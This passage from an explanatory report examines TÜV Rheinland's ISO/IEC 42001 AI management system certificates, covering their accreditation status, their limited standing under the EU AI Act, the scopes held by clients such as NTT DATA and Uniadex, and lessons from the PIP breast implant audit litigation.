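These arrangements have levels. IAF's members treated certificates as "equally reliable" if the accreditation bodies had signed at the upper level, which covers a general activity such as product certification. They treated certificates as equivalent only if those bodies had also signed for the particular standard, such as ISO 9001. An accreditation body can therefore be a full member of the system, with a recognised programme for information security but none for AI.

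The IAF and its sister organisation for laboratories closed on 1 January 2026, and the IAF's archived website directs readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents* still includes the IAF document on multinational certification bodies, now under Global ACI's name. Eight weeks after the IAF closed, DQS still told customers that ANAB was a member of it and that certificates under ANAB's accreditation were recognised within its framework.

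TÜV Rheinland of North America has been approved since 9 June 2015 to use the IAF's recognition mark for "applicable programs". ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist then, so the approval alone doesn't show that the mark covers AI certificates. A client that needs the mark can check with ANAB.

Japan's ISMS-AC signed the worldwide and Asia-Pacific arrangements for information security in 2018. At a meeting in the United Arab Emirates in July 2024, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation agreed to extend its regional arrangement to the accreditation of AI management system certification. On 12 June 2026, ISMS-AC said it still urgently needed to prepare to sign the extended arrangement. At that point, an AI management system certificate from TÜV Rheinland Japan under ISMS-AC's accreditation did not yet have formal recognition across the region.

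According to JIPDEC's January notice, ISMS-AC belongs to Global ACI and works towards internationally consistent accreditation. Membership is a weaker commitment than signing a mutual recognition arrangement that covers ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer in Singapore or Australia can still accept the certificate, because mutual recognition doesn't limit which certificates private customers may accept.

### No presumption of conformity under the AI Act

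The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The company with the applicant-screening chatbot would therefore have to meet requirements including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy before selling it in the EU.

Companies can make this easier by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that a recognised European standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives a system that conforms to the standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes the system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system.

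ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so conformity with it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements. This is true even if the auditor is accredited.

The label on a German standard shows whether the text is also a European standard. The German standards institute labelled its draft of the AI management standard "DIN ISO/IEC 42001" (DIN (2025)), which marks a national edition of an international text. It labelled its later draft of the auditors' standard "DIN EN ISO/IEC 42006" (DIN (2026)), where EN stands for a European standard. Even an EN label wouldn't be enough without the reference in the Official Journal.

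From the start, RvA told certification bodies that its pilot was separate from the implementation of the AI Act and that the two involved different perspectives on AI.

### The quality management system in Article 17

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which overlaps with an AIMS. Both require written responsibilities, risk management, data controls, testing and records, so the screening company could use much of its AIMS documentation for both.

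An AIMS helps an organisation reach objectives that it has largely set for itself, while the system in Article 17 has to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. A company can exclude controls in Annex A, but all thirteen elements of Article 17 are compulsory, although a small provider may implement them more simply. A provider also can't exclude a high-risk product by narrowing the system's scope.

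Some of the elements also go beyond the ISO standard. The screening company would need a strategy for regulatory compliance, including how it will handle changes to the chatbot. It would also have to monitor the chatbot after sale in the way the Act prescribes and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The incident plan in Annex A is for informing users, not the authorities. An auditor could therefore find no fault with the AIMS even if the company lacked one of these procedures.

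The Act lets the provider of a recruitment system carry out the conformity assessment itself. The screening company would check its own quality management system against Article 17, examine the chatbot's technical documentation and sign a declaration. It doesn't need a TÜV Rheinland certificate to do this, and having one doesn't exempt it from any of these steps.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286, and opened the draft for public comment in October 2025. Their decision to write it suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the need. A company that follows the draft gains no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC have adopted the standard and the Commission has published its reference.

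The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A three-year certificate issued in late 2026 will still be valid on both dates, so a company that treats it as proof of compliance may notice the gap only after the duties apply.

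TÜV NORD warns customers in *ISO/IEC 42001* that certification provides a strong foundation for regulatory compliance but "does not automatically fulfill all legal requirements". DEKRA makes a stronger claim, advertising that certification shows "regulatory readiness". In the announcement of its Japanese accreditation, TÜV Rheinland promises that companies can "demonstrate responsible AI governance" and build trust. The announcement doesn't mention the AI Act or promise legal compliance, so it doesn't overstate the certificate's standing in EU law. However, a customer who sells in Europe would learn more from TÜV NORD's warning.

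## The companies certified and what their certificates cover

TÜV Rheinland has publicly named three clients that hold its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: NTT DATA and Uniadex in Japan, and the software provider Unico. It also promotes the case of Trully, a Mexican fraud-detection company, but says only that Trully has implemented the standard.

| Client | Date | Scope | Issuing office |
|---|---|---|---|
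| NTT DATA | 7 November 2025 | Development and provision of the LITRON Generative Assistant | TÜV Rheinland Japan |
| Uniadex | Announced 21 January 2026 | Development, delivery and operation of Support GAI Chat, an internal application | TÜV Rheinland Japan |
| Unico | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trully | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

TÜV Rheinland does not appear to have published a total number of certificates for the group. TÜV Rheinland Japan identified its first and second certificates in its announcements, but other offices may have issued certificates without a press release. About 65 people attended a seminar that TÜV Rheinland Japan held in February 2026, including customers from banking, food manufacturing and medical devices. Their attendance shows some interest from those industries, but not how many of the companies later applied for certification.

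### NTT DATA's preparation

The LITRON Generative Assistant is an AI product that NTT DATA sells to other organisations. Its certificate was the first that TÜV Rheinland's Japanese company issued for ISO/IEC 42001 (TÜV Rheinland, 2025). Kyohei Fushida, who heads technology governance at NTT DATA Group, described the certification project in an online seminar in spring 2026, and JIPDEC published a report of his lecture. Fushida had reasons to present the project well, because NTT DATA also sells AI governance services and he considers the certification a good selling point for them. Even so, his is the most detailed public account of an ISO/IEC 42001 certification by TÜV Rheinland.

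NTT DATA already had an AI governance office, group-wide policies, guidelines on generative AI, and advisers who helped project teams reduce risks. Fushida wanted an outsider to assess these arrangements and find the gaps. He also expected the certificate to help NTT DATA compete for customers and strengthen its reputation in AI.

The company limited the certification to a product that it sells commercially and whose risks and value are clear, rather than covering all of its work with AI. According to Fushida, this let it start without overstretching itself and keep the rules close to how the team really worked. A small scope usually also means a shorter audit, but he didn't give cost as a reason.

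He divided the work into six steps:

1. **Gap analysis.** NTT DATA collected its existing rules, development processes and documents, compared them with the standard, and listed what was missing.
2. **Operating manual.** It wrote a manual for the AIMS and organised the related procedures.
3. **Practice.** It put the rules into use and checked, partly through internal audits, whether they worked.
4. **First audit.** The auditors mainly compared the company's rules and documents with the standard.
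5. **Corrections.** NTT DATA dealt with the auditors' findings, for example by adding documents.
6. **Second audit.** The auditors examined the documents again, together with the way the team applied them.

The two audits correspond to stages 1 and 2 of a first certification. Fushida described the order of the work but didn't say what the auditors found at stage 1, how long each step took or what the project cost.

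The preparation centred on the manual. It covers the scope, AI policy, legal requirements, project organisation, training, internal audits and management review, and connects the standard's requirements to rules that NTT DATA already had. A company that does this can refer to its existing procedures instead of writing new ones for the auditor. Fushida said that the care put into the manual made it much easier both to complete the audit and to run the system afterwards.

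### Who did what, and what was difficult

At NTT DATA, the governance office designed the management system and wrote the rules, while the product's developers ran it from day to day. Fushida explained that the standard strongly emphasizes who is responsible and who decides, so the company defined the roles so they didn't depend on particular individuals.

This division of responsibilities is sensible, because developers know when a model changes and a central office can keep the rules consistent. It does not settle who carried out the internal audits. The standard requires internal auditors to be objective, which would be hard for the governance office when judging its own rules and for the developers when judging their own compliance. NTT DATA is large enough to find another auditor internally, but a company of thirty people might have to hire an outsider.

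Fushida named three difficulties. The standard describes the state an organisation must reach but not how to reach it, so his team had to work out the intent of the requirements and decide how far to apply them. The team also had to write rules that worked across departments and settle who had the final say. Finally, AI development moves fast, and the team had to fit the new rules into existing processes without slowing the work too much.

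The auditors praised NTT DATA for its reliable AI risk management, its leadership in AI governance, and the sophistication of its risk management. Fushida reported these points as brief headings, without examples. They concern the organisation and do not measure how often the LITRON Generative Assistant gives a wrong answer.

### Two versions of NTT DATA's certificate

Fushida's slides for the seminar date the certification to 7 November 2025, and TÜV Rheinland's press release followed on 27 November. TÜV Rheinland Japan received its accreditation from ISMS-AC only in January 2026, so the original certificate could not have been issued under it. Neither the company's announcement nor Fushida's lecture mentions another accreditation, and it is unclear whether the original certificate had one.

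NTT DATA later received a version of its certificate that bears the ISMS-AC accreditation. The slides, dated 16 March 2026, include a photograph of the handover, so it took place within about two months of the accreditation. In the headline of a press release listed in the slides, TÜV Rheinland announced accredited certificates for both NTT DATA Group and Uniadex. The handover may have taken place at the ceremony in Tokyo on 4 February, where both clients spoke, but TÜV Rheinland didn't specify in its English report of the event which certificates it presented.

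The new version came well before NTT DATA's first surveillance audit was due. ISMS-AC may, like ANAB, allow this for clients whose audits its assessors have watched, but no public information shows whether they watched NTT DATA's audit. A customer who receives a copy of the certificate should check which version it is.

The sources also differ slightly on who holds the certificate. TÜV Rheinland named two companies, NTT DATA Group Corporation and NTT DATA Japan, whereas the slides list only the AI governance office within the group company. Both could be correct if the office manages the system on behalf of the two companies. The certificate, with any annex listing sites and units, would resolve this.

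### Uniadex, Unico and Trully

Uniadex, an IT services company in the Japanese BIPROGY group, received the second certificate issued by TÜV Rheinland's Japanese company. According to TÜV Rheinland (2026), the certificate covers the development, delivery and operation of Support GAI Chat, a generative AI application for internal use. Uniadex built the application on knowledge and vendor information from its support services, and it already had uniform rules for managing that material.

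The certificate is partly meant to reassure customers, and the internal support chatbot it covers can affect them indirectly if an employee passes on a wrong answer. The chatbot is also a manageable place to practise. Uniadex wants to develop the application further for GASSAI, the group's managed IT service, and to widen its certificate. Until it widens the certificate, GASSAI customers can't assume that it covers the AI in that service.

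Much less is known about the other two companies, Unico and Trully (legal name Truface). On its web page about the standard, TÜV Rheinland presents Unico as a reference case and says the company achieved certification. It also offers a webinar on Trully that promises to explain "the real benefits of certification". This suggests that Trully is certified but doesn't confirm it, because a company can implement the standard without a certificate. The page gives no date, scope or issuing office for either company.

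TÜV Rheinland's two Latin American examples, Unico and Trully, may belong to the same corporate group. Biometric Update's *Brazilian digital ID firm Unico acquires Oz Forensics and Trully.AI* reports that a Brazilian digital identity company called Unico bought Trully. TÜV Rheinland doesn't identify its Unico as the Brazilian company, but the acquisition makes this likely. If they are the same company, one certificate could cover both Unico and Trully, or each could have its own.

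The scope of Trully's certificate would be particularly useful to know. In 2024 Trully presented a "digital fraud bureau" for Mexico that uses facial biometrics and other warning signs to detect identity fraud, according to Vocero, a Mexican news site. If such a system wrongly flags an honest person, a bank may refuse that person an account. A certificate covering the fraud bureau would mean that the auditors had looked at how Trully assesses and manages such effects, whereas one covering only an internal programming assistant, for example, would not.

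### How to read a certificate

A certificate is usually a page or two long, and a customer can check the main points in a few minutes. Outsiders can look up certificates online in Certipedia, TÜV Rheinland's database. Certificates for different management standards have similar layouts, so TÜV Rheinland's 2025 certificate for DIN, the German standards institute, is a useful example, even though it concerns quality management under ISO 9001.

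The DIN certificate describes the certified activities as consulting and managing the process of writing standards, and an annex lists the locations. TÜV Rheinland Cert GmbH in Cologne issued the certificate, which is valid from 14 April 2025 to 13 April 2028. The issuer would matter on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the Cologne company has no known accreditation for that standard.

A certificate from TÜV Rheinland's competitor TÜV SÜD (2025) shows what the scope of an AI management system can look like. It covers the development and deployment of online software for financial services clients by Unique AG, a Zurich software company. According to the scope, the software is based on pre-trained AI models that either come from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service or are supplied by the client. A bank can therefore tell that the certificate covers Unique's work with these models, but not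 conclude that the auditors examined how Microsoft or OpenAI trained them.

TÜV SÜD South Asia, not a Swiss or German company, issued the certificate, so a client's location does not show which office certified it. The certificate also refers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, but this is only the certification body's own statement about the rules it followed. A reader can find out whether an accreditation body has checked it by looking for an accreditation symbol and then confirming that the accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001.

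Unique's certificate is valid for three years if the company passes its annual audits, so a copy downloaded in the first year may no longer be valid in the second. Customers should ask the certification body for the certificate's current status and the certified company for its statement of applicability.

### What a narrow scope leaves out

NTT DATA provides IT services in more than 50 countries, but its certificate covers one product, the LITRON Generative Assistant. The company plans to offer AI agents that break a task into steps and carry them out with help from specialised agents for fields such as law, accounting and sales. Customers can't rely on the certificate for systems other than the LITRON Generative Assistant, or for the AI that NTT DATA's own staff use in recruitment or accounting, unless that AI forms part of the certified work.

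Fushida described agents as harder to govern than earlier AI. In his view, a check before release no longer guarantees safety when a system carries out work by itself, so governance has to continue throughout its use. The products that most need this ongoing governance may therefore fall outside a company's first certificate. NTT DATA has said it intends to widen its certificate's scope, which would require its auditors to look at more of these products.

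The scope is also limited to the company's role. NTT DATA's certificate covers development and provision, so it doesn't cover what a customer does with the product. If a hospital connected the assistant to outdated treatment guidelines and told its doctors to trust the answers, the hospital would have to deal with the error through its own management system. NTT DATA would still be expected to tell customers about the product's limits.

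Certificates from other certification bodies vary widely in scope. DNV's first accredited certificate in Greater China covers five applications with AI functions on HONOR's phones and other devices. CERTINSPECT's certificate for ASSIST Software covers all the company's technical operations, including software development, network design, telecommunications and research, according to Romania Insider's *ASSIST Software Clears One of the World's Newest AI Audits*.

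For someone buying a particular product, a narrow certificate that includes it can be more useful than a broad one. HONOR's customers can ask which five applications are certified and get a definite answer. ASSIST Software's scope description covers far more activities but doesn't identify any AI systems, so a customer would have to ask which ones the auditors sampled. Auditors who spread their time across many systems may also see less of each.

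### The PIP breast implants

A system audit can miss a serious fault even within its scope, especially if the company deceives the auditors. This happened to TÜV Rheinland with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. EU law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess certain products. PIP hired a TÜV Rheinland company for this work.

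In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff had hidden the evidence before the auditors' visits, which TÜV Rheinland announced in advance. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

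Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have noticed the wrong silicone if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products* (C-219/15) on 16 February 2017.

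The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and left the conditions for liability to national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

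French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. A commercial court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the Aix judgment in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court ruled in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Disputes over compensation continued afterwards.

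TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. It said that it had checked the quality system and documents as the law required, and that it had no duty to test the implants or search for fraud. The EU court's judgment supports much of this, but not the idea that an auditor may ignore warning signs. The dispute was therefore largely about what the auditors should have noticed in the records they had.

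Unlike the PIP audits, an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and passing it doesn't authorise a company to sell a product. For high-risk devices such as breast implants, the notified body also had to examine the product's design documents, which an AIMS audit doesn't require. The PIP judgments interpret the law on medical devices, so they don't establish what an AI auditor owes to the people an AI system affects.

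Both kinds of audit still have the weakness that PIP exploited, because auditors rely heavily on records and on what the company shows them. The company with the applicant-screening chatbot could present careful tests of one language model while running a cheaper, untested one for its customers. An auditor who read only the test reports would find nothing wrong. Comparing the reports with the supplier's invoices or the live system's logs might reveal the switch, much as Schmitt argued that PIP's invoices would have revealed the silicone.

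The EU has since changed its rules for medical devices. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit, at least once every five years, to each manufacturer whose quality system they assess. The rules for certifying AI management systems do not require unannounced visits.
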